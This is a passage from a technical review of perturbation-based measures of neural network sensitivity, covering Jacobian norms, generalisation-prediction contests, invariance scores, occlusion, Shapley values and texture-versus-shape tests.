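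p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

The derivative of p with respect to that difference is p(1 − p). Let w be the list of derivatives of z₁ − z₂ with respect to the input numbers, and ‖w‖ its length. By the chain rule, the first row of the Jacobian is p(1 − p)w. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the second row is the same with a minus sign. Adding up the squares gives

‖J‖ = √2 · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖.

The table applies this to a network that gives the correct class various probabilities. The cross-entropy loss, which training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability.

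| Probability of the correct class | Answer | Loss | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.01 | 0.014‖w‖ |
| 0.90 | right | 0.11 | 0.127‖w‖ |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.69 | 0.354‖w‖ |
| 0.10 | wrong | 2.30 | 0.127‖w‖ |
| 0.01 | wrong | 4.61 | 0.014‖w‖ |

The norm is largest when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 25 times smaller when it gives one class 99%, whether or not that class is correct. Low sensitivity at a single input is therefore no evidence that the network's answer is correct. Novak and colleagues derived much the same curve for any number of classes, assuming that the logits' slopes vary little between classes and inputs.

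With many classes, a low norm can also mean that the network gives them all similar probabilities. Language models, for example, choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). For these models, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) approximates the norm for changes to the last internal values, not to the text itself. The approximation is proportional to √(S₂ − 2S₃ + S₂²), where S₂ is the sum of the squared probabilities and S₃ is the sum of their cubes. The square root is 0.5 when two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and about 0.004 when 50,000 tokens are equally likely.

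The average over many images can still be informative, because a network that makes uncertain predictions on many new images probably gets many of them wrong. Some of the correlation then comes from the network's confidence rather than from how steeply its logits vary. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than that of the probabilities.

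### Sensitivity before and after softmax

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) found the opposite in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, which extended the work to convolutional networks, including VGG and ResNet. To compute their measure S, they add random noise to the input, average the resulting changes over all the logits, and take the variance of that average. They compared how well S and the Jacobian norm correlated with test loss on four designs trained on CIFAR-10.

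| Measure | After softmax | Before softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| Response to noise (S) | 0.381 | 0.648 |

Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the poor results after softmax to confident mistakes, and the two-class calculation supports this explanation. Another difference between the studies is that Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the loss, which depends heavily on how confident the mistakes are.

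The scale of the logits could explain some of the correlation with loss. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0 and a wrong class has a logit of 4, for a loss of about 4. Doubling every logit in the network doubles its response to noise and raises this loss to about 8, but changes none of the answers. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between loss and accuracy, and suggest rescaling the outputs to reduce it. Labatie's normalised sensitivity compares how much the noise grows with how much the differences between inputs grow, so doubling the logits leaves it unchanged. However, Labatie studied only untrained networks.

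Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the average logit has no effect on the answer. S can therefore only work as a stand-in for changes in the individual logits.

Forouzesh and colleagues explain the correlation through the variance of a network's predictions, which is how much they would differ if one trained the network again. The expected squared error is the sum of a systematic error called bias, this variance, and noise in the labels. If the network fits plenty of training data almost perfectly, the bias should be small and variance should make up most of the error. Under strong assumptions, which they call crude, the variance is roughly proportional to S. By this argument, S should fail when some labels are wrong, because it takes no account of labels, and it should do worse when training data is scarce.

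The same relationship appeared in fully connected networks trained to predict house prices in Boston, so it is not confined to images or to classification. The next section describes a later competition that compared many possible predictors of generalisation.

### Does lowering sensitivity help?

Forouzesh and colleagues caution that their correlation does not establish a cause. The paired experiments by Novak and colleagues do not establish one either, because each changed much more than sensitivity. Random labels, for example, force a network to give similar images different answers, which makes it sensitive, and they contain nothing that would help it with new images. The norm and the gap would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

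A more direct test is to penalise sensitivity during training. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, added a multiple of the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the loss of a convolutional network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.5% to 75.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They report better accuracy from penalising the largest row of their Jacobian, which corresponds to the most influential input number. If lower sensitivity does help, the Frobenius norm may not be the best measure of it to penalise.

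*Neural Expansion* reports a much larger effect. The researchers measured how far they could move from a training image in a given direction before the network's answer changed. They then trained some networks to classify altered training images correctly, which should widen the region around each image where the answer stays the same, and others to misclassify them confidently, which should shrink it. Accuracy on MNIST was 87.4% with ordinary training, 89.0% with wider regions and 75.2% with narrower ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 85.3%, 86.4% and 77.9%.

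The extra training examples could explain this result more simply than the causal effect the paper says it supports. The first treatment adds examples with correct labels, as data augmentation does, and the second adds examples with wrong labels. Either could change accuracy even if the width of the stable regions had no effect. The starting accuracy was also unusually low for MNIST, on which an ordinary network trained by Levene and Harris scored 97.9%.

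Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, used a symmetry to lower sensitivity. A small transformer classified jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a gluon or a W boson. A penalty discouraged it from changing its output under Lorentz boosts, which describe the same jet as seen by a moving observer. The penalty made the transformer less sensitive to random errors in the particles' momentum and barely changed its accuracy (94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without). When Z bosons replaced the W bosons, accuracy was higher with the penalty (78.4%) than without it (76.6%). This is weak evidence of a benefit on out-of-distribution data, because each version had only three runs, with a spread of nearly 2 points.

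### How sensitive should the function be?

Novak and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where the true function is itself insensitive, but nobody can write down the true function from photographs to labels and measure its sensitivity. In *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead chose the true functions themselves, using three formulas with one or two inputs. They generated data from each formula, added noise to the outputs, and trained small ReLU networks to recover the formulas.

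Shi and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The usual bound is the product of the layers' maximum stretching factors, and it can be very loose. They describe a tent-shaped function with slopes of 1 and −1, built from two ReLU units, for which the product is 2. Ten copies in a row still have no slope steeper than 1, but the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Their bound accounts for the fact that the two units are never active together, and it gives exactly 1.

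The experiments used 500 data points to compare networks with and without the penalty in 24 settings, repeating each 100 times. In every setting, the penalty reduced the steepest slope found by 31% to 75%. Its effect on error was mixed. The table shows three settings. Errors are in thousandths, and each arrow runs from the value without the penalty to the value with it.

| Setting | Error | Steepest slope | True steepest slope |
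|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A, one input, high noise | 11.00 → 11.25 | 34.34 → 15.18 | 12.56 |
| Formula C, one input, low noise | 0.64 → 0.82 | 9.15 → 4.14 | 3.58 |
| Formula C, two inputs, high noise | 12.43 → 9.14 | 6.58 → 2.36 | 3.58 |

In the first setting, sensitivity fell by about 56% while error rose by about 2%. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly, but error rose by 28% in one of the other two rows and fell by 26% in the other. Error fell in all 12 settings with two inputs and rose in 10 of the 12 with one, plausibly because data points are sparser in two dimensions, which gives an unpenalised network more room to fit the noise. Sensitivity here is also the steepest slope anywhere on a grid, so a penalty can change it greatly by flattening one steep spot, without much effect on the average error.

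In the last row, the penalised network was also flatter than the formula it was supposed to learn. It still had the lower error, presumably because it fitted the noise less. With enough clean data, the same flatness would increase the error.

Tight limits on sensitivity have reduced accuracy in language modelling. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text with its Lipschitz constant held below 10. An ordinary model scored 39.4%, and matching it required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Multiplying the limits of many layers can overstate the true Lipschitz constant enormously, so a bound that size doesn't show that the model is extremely sensitive. The tight limit may also have ruled out insensitive functions that would have done well, so the low score doesn't show that language requires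 high sensitivity.

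## Can perturbation tests predict accuracy on unseen data?

Predicting accuracy can mean two tasks. A developer who has trained many networks may want to rank them by generalisation gap using only the training data, for instance because there is too little data to set some aside for testing. A developer who has deployed one network may want to know its accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Perturbation tests have had moderate success at ranking networks. They can also help to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, but only if the developer makes an assumption about the missing labels.

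### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of a contest to rank trained networks by their generalisation gaps. Each entrant wrote a program that took in a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which should be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers had trained every network until it classified nearly all its training images correctly or reached a fixed loss, so differences in the gap came almost entirely from test accuracy. Two networks of the same design, both with 100% training accuracy, sometimes differed by 20 percentage points on test images.

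Entrants could download two of the eight sets of networks and try their programs on two more through an online leaderboard. The final ranking depended on the other four, which they had never seen. Within each set, the networks differed in their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as depth, width and batch size.

A useless measure can look good if it tracks a hyperparameter. For example, if the deeper networks in a set generalise better, a measure that only reflects depth will rank the networks fairly well, but a developer who already knows the depths will learn nothing new from it. The organisers therefore compared pairs of networks with the same depth, or the same values of other hyperparameters. For each pair, they recorded which network had the larger gap and which had the larger value of the measure. They then calculated the mutual information between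 the two records, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, as a share of its maximum. They repeated this with different hyperparameters held fixed and kept the lowest result.

Entrants report this score on a scale from 0 to 100. If a measure picks out the network with the larger gap in a share c of the pairs in a group, and there are no ties, its score for the group is

score = 100 × [1 + c log₂ c + (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)].

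Guessing (c = 50%) scores 0, and measures that pick correctly in 60%, 75% and 90% of pairs score about 3, 19 and 53. A measure that ranked every pair backwards would score 100, because reversing its rankings would give the right order.

In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe the winning entry and compare it with older measures. One of these, the VC-dimension, measures how many different labellings a type of network can fit. It scored 0.00 on both sets they report, as expected for a measure that depends only on the network's design. Even with hyperparameters held fixed, a correlation between sensitivity and the gap does not prove that one causes the other, because the organisers never changed a network's sensitivity directly to see whether its gap changed too.

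### The runner-up's augmentation score

Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, came second with a score based on altered training images. Their program works as follows:

1. Alter a training image, for instance by flipping it left to right.
2. If the network's answer stays the same, add the difference between that answer's probabilities before and after.
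3. If the answer changes, add a fixed penalty for that type of alteration.
4. Add up the results over many images and alterations.

A network receives 0.15 penalty points if a flip lowers its probability of "cat" from 95% to 80%, and 6 if the flip changes its answer to "dog". In the best version, the penalty was 12 for a flip combined with stronger colours, 3 for reducing the image to its edges, 2 for cropping it or erasing a patch, and 1 for changing only the brightness or colour strength. Aithal and colleagues meant to penalise failures on mild alterations most heavily and chose the exact values by trial.

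This version scored 41.8 on the public networks but 10.6 on the private ones. These scores correspond to roughly 86% and 69% of pairs under the formula. The penalties may have fitted peculiarities of the public networks, but an augmentation-based measure that Natekar and Sharma also tried fell too, from an average of 35.0 on the two leaderboard sets to 9.3 on the four final ones.

Natekar and Sharma give reasons to distrust hand-picked alterations. An alteration that suits one dataset may not suit another. Mirroring works for pictures of cats, for example, but not for digits, because a mirrored 2 is not a normal 2. Some alterations also take an image so far from the training data that every network performs at chance, whatever its test accuracy. And networks trained on altered images are hard to compare with networks that were not. The organisers' descriptions mention augmented training data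 for three of the four final sets and for none of the earlier ones. This could explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because Natekar and Sharma's augmentation-based measure did worst (1.3) on the final set without augmentation.

### Response curves

In the winning entry, Natekar and Sharma instead averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and checked whether the network still gave that class. This blending moves an image towards another training image and requires no knowledge of what the images show. They multiplied the error rate on the blends by a clustering index, which compares how spread out each class is inside the network with how far apart the classes are.

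Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, replaced the single half-and-half blend with a range. To score a network, they

1. blend each image x with another image x′ to get (1 − α)x + αx′, starting from α = 0;
2. measure the network's accuracy on the blends;
3. repeat this for larger values of α, up to 0.5, and plot accuracy against α;
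4. compare the curve with that of an ideal network, whose accuracy stays at 100%.

For the comparison, they borrow from the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. They plot the area under the curve so far against α, which gives a straight line for the ideal network and a line that sags below it for a real one. The Gi-score is the area between the two lines divided by the area under the straight one. If t is α rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and A(t) is the accuracy at t, this works out as

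Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − t)(1 − A(t)) dt.

The factor 1 − t gives the most weight to accuracy lost at small perturbations. Suppose two networks both have 50% accuracy on half-and-half blends. One keeps 100% accuracy until t = 0.5 and then drops to 50%, which gives it a Gi-score of 0.125. The other drops to 50% almost at once, which gives it a Gi-score of 0.5. A test that uses only half-and-half blends cannot distinguish them. Schiff and colleagues found similar pairs among the competition's 550 networks.

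The table gives competition scores for two versions of the Gi-score, for half-and-half blends alone, and for the winning entry. The second version of the Gi-score blends images of different classes after the network's first layer. "VGG" and "NiN" are two designs of convolutional network, and the CINIC-10 networks use a third.

| Set of networks | Gi, same class | Gi, different classes | Half-and-half only | Winner |
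|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.8 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 30.5 | 22.6 | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| House numbers, NiN | 41.8 | 12.2 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 23.0 | 12.6 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 11.5 | 8.4 | 19.5 | 15.9 |
| Flowers, NiN | 42.4 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 44.0 |
| Pets, NiN | 16.2 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 5.1 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
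| Average | 21.4 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 21.4 |

Same-class blends revealed almost nothing about the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The same measure scored 30.5 for NiN networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the images alone cannot explain the poor result. Its other poor result was also for VGG networks. The different-class version did better on both sets of VGG networks and worse on all the other sets. Schiff and colleagues tried eight versions of their scores on sets whose gaps were already known, so picking the best version for each design afterwards would exaggerate how well the method works on a new design.

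The paper's best average, 23.6, came from combining the same-class Gi-score with accuracy on half-and-half blends. The two complement each other, perhaps because the Gi-score's weight, 1 − t, is zero at the largest blend, which is the point the half-and-half test measures.

Schiff and colleagues also trained networks and tried to predict the gap on test images that they had randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured. They used the same type of alteration to draw the response curve. The Gi-score ranged from 15 to 59 on the competition's scale and beat two simpler measures in 14 of 16 comparisons. This problem is easier because the tester knows how the new images will differ from the old ones.

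### Effective invariance

A ranking does not say how accurate any of the networks is, and the competition's test images came from the same source as its training images. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, worked with images from other sources, using a measure that requires no labels. They call it effective invariance, or EI. Let p be the probability that a network gives its answer for an image, and let p′ be the probability that it gives its answer for a transformed copy. Then

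EI = √(p × p′) if the two answers are the same, and 0 if they differ.

If a network classifies a photograph as a dog with 90% probability and a rotated copy as a dog with 40%, its EI is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Deng and colleagues averaged EI over the images in a test set, separately for rotations by 90°, 180° and 270° and for the removal of colour.

One study tested 150 ImageNet models on eight test sets. One was the ordinary validation set, which comes from the same source as the training data. Three were versions of ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect similar photographs. The other four contained sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs, and unaltered photographs that researchers had selected because a particular network misclassified them.

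For both rotation and colour removal, the correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.88 on the blurred and specially selected photographs. On the other sets, it was above 0.91 for rotation, while for colour removal it was above 0.84 on three of those sets. Part of the benefit came from including confidence. On out-of-distribution data, plain consistency, which only checks whether the answers match, correlated somewhat less well with accuracy, and confidence alone predicted accuracy poorly.

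Predictions of accuracy can have considerable errors even when the correlation is high. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across models and a correlation of 0.92 with EI. The errors from the best straight-line fit then have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.92²) × 10, or about 4 points, but the correlation doesn't limit how large the error can be for any one model. Deng and colleagues calculated their correlations with the log-odds of accuracy, log(a/(1 − a)), instead of accuracy a itself. An error of one unit on that scale can turn 50% into 73%, or 95% into 98%.

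On the hardest sets, a few strong models may account for much of the correlation. Of the 150 models, 83 scored below 20% on the blurred and specially selected photographs. Most models trained only on ImageNet were scattered at the low end, while those trained on more data had higher accuracy and higher EI. The rank correlation, which is less affected by such a split, was between 0.70 and 0.86.

To predict accuracy from EI, a developer needs to know the line that relates them. Fitting it to many models on the new test set would require labels for that set. Deng and colleagues suggest following one model across many test sets instead. They used Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificially damaged photographs, which keep the labels of the originals. For each of three models, EI and accuracy had a correlation above 0.93 across these sets. A developer could fit the line on these sets and use it to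 estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled photographs. The estimate would be good only if the new photographs followed the same line, which they may not, because a change of country or camera may not resemble added fog or blur.

### Neighbourhood invariance

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to text in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. The network classifies ten altered copies of each input, and their measure, which they later renamed neighbourhood invariance, is the share of copies that receive the most common answer. If seven copies of a review get four stars, two get five and one gets three, the score is 0.7. This measure is similar to consistency, but it compares the copies with one another instead of with the original.

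For text, the copies can be made by translating a sentence into another language and back. Ng and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks to classify images, predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the networks on data from other sources, such as reviews of a different category of product. Their measure predicted performance better than the alternatives in all but one combination of task and evaluation method.

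Scoring the networks requires no labels, but Ng and colleagues needed labels to convert a score into an accuracy. To predict how well a network trained on one review category would do on another, they fitted a line relating score to accuracy, using networks trained on the remaining categories and tested on the same target reviews. This requires labels for the target reviews, and anyone who has those can measure the network's accuracy directly. Without them, we can use the scores to rank networks, but not to tell whether the best one is right 60% or 90% of the time.

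Ng and colleagues also randomly changed some training labels in most of their text experiments, to get a wide enough range of accuracies. Novak and colleagues showed that random labels make networks both more sensitive and worse on new data. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the corrupted labels, and it might be weaker among networks trained only on clean data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls neighbourhood invariance a promising way to predict performance on out-of-distribution data, but adds no new experiments.

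### Stable answers that are wrong

A network that labels every image a cat also scores a perfect 1 for neighbourhood invariance and, if it is fully confident, for effective invariance. An invariance score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the network is accurate on some data. The competition provided that evidence by including only networks that fitted their training data, as Novak and colleagues had done.

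A network with high training accuracy can still fail in the same way on new data. For example, it might classify all clear photographs correctly but classify every foggy one as a cat. A developer could notice this without labels, because the network would predict "cat" far too often.

Shortcuts are harder to notice. Model B, from the first section, tells squares from circles by colour. Rotating the picture by 90° doesn't change its colour, so Model B's answers are perfectly invariant to this rotation on every source of data. Its accuracy still falls when colour and shape agree less often, though its answers can be just as varied as before. Removing the colour would reveal the shortcut, but the tester would first have to think of testing colour.

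The correlations that Deng and colleagues found must therefore depend on which networks and images they included. Azulay and Weiss's results on typicality suggest one reason for such correlations. Networks tend to be less stable on images unlike their training data, and they are probably less accurate on those images too. Changing a network's invariance directly could remove the correlation. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be rotation-invariant may not follow their trend. In their tests, networks trained with heavy augmentation did not follow the trend on the specially selected photographs.

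### Fragile measures

A useful measure should also stay roughly the same when a change in training doesn't affect the network's accuracy. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of generalisation fail this requirement, including the path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along all the routes through a network. They trained ResNet-50 on different amounts of Fashion-MNIST data. With one training algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to another algorithm barely changed the test error, but the path norm was then near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily.

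They also compared pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The path norm typically differed by a factor of about 2.9. A measure based on the product of the layers' maximum stretching factors, which also appears in the usual bound on the Lipschitz constant, differed by a factor of about 10²⁸. The number of parameters did not differ at all, but it predicts generalisation poorly, so a measure can be stable without being useful.

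The measures that Zhang and Louis tested cover the size of the weights, the distance the weights moved in training, the margins between answers, several theoretical bounds and the number of parameters. Some of the bounds involve perturbing the weights, but none of the measures perturbs inputs, so the criticism does not apply directly to augmentation scores, response curves or invariance scores.

In many modern networks, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. Zhang and Louis used this to inflate weight-based measures by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. This cause of fragility cannot affect a perturbation test, which uses only the outputs and so gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function.

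Perturbation tests may also be fragile because retrained networks with nearly equal test scores might respond differently to blended or rotated images, as D'Amour and colleagues found with other probing inputs. Measures that use confidence can also change when no answers do. Doubling every logit, for example, can raise the probability of the chosen class from 88% to 98%, and EI rises with it. Zhang and Louis suggest that logits can keep growing after a network fits all its training data. EI might then rise during further training even if accuracy did not, whereas plain consistency would be unaffected. They recommend that anyone who proposes a measure vary the learning rate, the training algorithm, the length of training and the difficulty of the data, and report how the measure responds.

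### Recent work on estimating accuracy without labels

Perturbation is only one way to estimate accuracy without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several others, including importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. If 80% of the old photographs were taken by day, its accuracy on them is 90%. If only 40% of the new photographs were taken by day, its estimated accuracy on them is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%.

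This calculation assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has not changed, which the paper calls a common assumption among such methods. Any method that uses only unlabelled data must assume something about the labels. For example, two new datasets with two possible classes could have identical inputs but opposite labels. A network would give the same outputs on both and respond identically to every perturbation, so any label-free method must give the same estimate for both, even though a network that is 90% accurate on one would be 10% accurate on the other.

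Real changes are rarely so extreme, but unlabelled data may not show which type of change has occurred. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of change is generally difficult or impossible to identify.

Estimates can still be useful when developers have good reason to expect a particular type of change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that compares a detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training data. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to notice that a detector has stopped working, but it might not distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 14%. The method presumably needs the classes to remain about as common as they were in training.

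## Which parts of an input does a network rely on?

To check whether a network relies on a suspected shortcut, a tester can change that part of the input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes. The tester might remove the part, replace it with something that points to a different answer, or suppress one kind of information, such as texture, throughout the image. These methods can give very different impressions of the same network. The best-known result, that image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, came from images in which the two pointed to different answers, and tests that use suppression cast doubt on it.

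### Covering one part at a time

The simplest method is occlusion. The tester slides a grey square across a photograph, records how far the score for the correct class falls at each position, and maps the results. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, trace the approach to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of images with grey masks. For text, the tester deletes words instead.

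Ivanovs and colleagues also describe a case well suited to occlusion. A classifier recognised horses with unusually high precision because some horse photographs carried a copyright tag. It missed the horse when the tag was removed, and adding the tag to an image of a car made it classify the car as a horse.

Covering one part of an input at a time can mislead when two parts carry the same information. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it detects a cat's face or a cat's tail, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that shows both, covering just the face or just the tail doesn't change the output, because the other is still visible. The occlusion map is therefore blank, even though covering both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

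Testing every combination would solve the problem, but there are too many. A photograph divided into a 7 × 7 grid has about 560 trillion combinations of squares.

### Averaging over removal orders

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total change among the parts. Imagine removing the parts one after another until none is left, and credit each part with the drop in output at the moment of its removal. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. For d parts,

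vᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)],

where the sum runs over all d! orders, S is the set of parts still present after part i has gone, and c(S) is the output with only those parts present, minus the output with none.

The cat's face and tail can be removed in two orders. Removing the face first changes nothing, and removing the tail then lowers the output by 1. In the other order, removing the face causes the whole drop. Each part's Shapley value is the average of its two drops, (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The values always add up to the total change, here 1, because the drops within each order do.

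A part's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the parts can be added. Ten parts have 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually average over a random sample of them, as *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) explains. The paper uses Shapley values to divide up the effects of several simultaneous changes to a whole image, such as blurring and recolouring.

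Because Shapley values are averages, they can be the same for networks that combine the parts differently. If the network required both the face and the tail, whichever part was removed first would get all the credit, and the Shapley values would again be 1/2 each.

| | Face OR tail | Face AND tail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one part goes | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both parts go | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
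| Fewest parts to keep for an output of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest parts to remove for an output of 0 | 2 | 1 |

### Learned masks

The last two rows of the table correspond to a different method, in which a program searches for the most important region instead of testing fixed squares. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi describe it in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). The program blurs everything outside a mask of fixed area, say 10% of the picture, and adjusts the mask to make the score for the correct class as high as possible. It repeats this for several areas and reports the smallest mask that keeps the score at least as high as on the original photograph. They also run the search in reverse, looking for the region whose blurring lowers the score most.

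For one photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture. Blurring a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole picture.

Searching for a region to keep and searching for a region to blur can select different parts of the input. In the OR example, the smallest region to keep contains only the face or only the tail, while the smallest region to blur contains both. A tester who saw only the mask of the region to keep might conclude that the other part was irrelevant.

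A search that allows any mask also tends to find odd patterns that work like an attack on the network and do little to explain its normal behaviour. Fong and colleagues therefore allow only masks with smooth edges. These masks are easier to interpret, but the "smallest" region is then only the smallest smooth one the search found.

### Texture against shape

Masks locate important regions, but a region can contain several cues. A patch of elephant skin has a colour, a texture and perhaps part of an outline. To separate texture from shape, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which the two conflict for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks classified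 correctly.

People and networks then chose among 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, while ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22.1% and the texture in the rest. The three other networks also chose texture more often than shape.

Training could reverse this preference. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape in 81% of cases. Another, trained on both versions and then on the originals alone, classified ordinary photographs slightly more accurately than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%).

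Many researchers took the experiment to show that convolutional networks mainly use texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to that reading:

- The transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline.
- It filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image.
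- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead. To remove texture, they smoothed the image with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table compares their results with those of the earlier experiment.

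| Measure | Standard ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues: answers that match the shape | 22.1% | 95.9% |
| Conflicting cues: answers that match the texture | 77.9% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy kept without texture | 79.5% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy kept without overall shape | 83.2% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy kept without local shape | 27.6% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy kept without colour | 92.4% | 99.9% |

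### Why the numbers differ

These results can both be correct, because a network can favor texture when it conflicts with shape without needing texture to classify an image. For example, a made-up network might give a class 2 points if the shape fits and 3 if the texture fits. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network's answer matches the texture in every such conflict. For an ordinary cat with its texture smoothed away, "cat" still gets 2 points and everything else gets 0. This network has a texture bias of 100% but loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

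The content of the "texture" probably matters too. If it included pieces of outline, a network that relies on local shape could have chosen the texture class because of them. Burgert and colleagues interpret the older result this way.

Their own comparison is also uneven. On their measures, which run from 0 (all gone) to 1 (untouched), smoothing left texture at 0.52, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left shape at 0.18. The network may have performed better on smoothed images partly because smoothing removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. They acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it. The 79.5% and 27.6% figures are therefore good evidence that this ResNet-50 can do without much of the texture, but weaker evidence that it relies on local shape more than on texture.

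The features that networks relied on also varied with training and subject matter. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 61.8% of its accuracy when local shape was removed from the images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. It therefore makes little sense to call texture bias a general property of convolutional networks.

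The newest re-examination, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), criticises the scoring as well as the images. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This was a problem in practice, because when networks trained on ImageNet could choose any class, and not only the 16 categories, they identified the shape in 4% of the old conflict images on average and the texture in 21%.

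Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures and scored how highly each network ranked the correct class. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's total score on the new pictures and 0.77 on the old ones. But the new shapes come from classes such as clocks and hourglasses, while the textures come from different classes, such as strawberries and brain coral. The nearly equal shape and texture scores on the new pictures therefore show that the network can use either cue, but not which it would follow if the two conflicted in the same object. Kim and colleagues also validate their test partly by checking that various training methods have the effects they expected, so the test is less useful for finding out whether those expectations are right.

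### Sensitivity by frequency band

Shape and texture are hard to define, but spatial frequency is not. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carry fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured sensitivity to each band in CLIP models, which match images with text. Their program works as follows:

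1. Take two images of different classes and split each into low (0–25% of the maximum frequency), middle (25–80%) and high (80–100%) bands.
2. Replace one band of the first image with that of the second in small steps, keeping the other bands fixed.
3. Add up the changes in the logit along the way and divide by the size of the change in the band.

After further training on CIFAR-10, a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 was 1.59 times as sensitive to the low band as to the high one. The ratio was 3.18 for a version built on a transformer and 0.57 for one built on the deeper ResNet-101.

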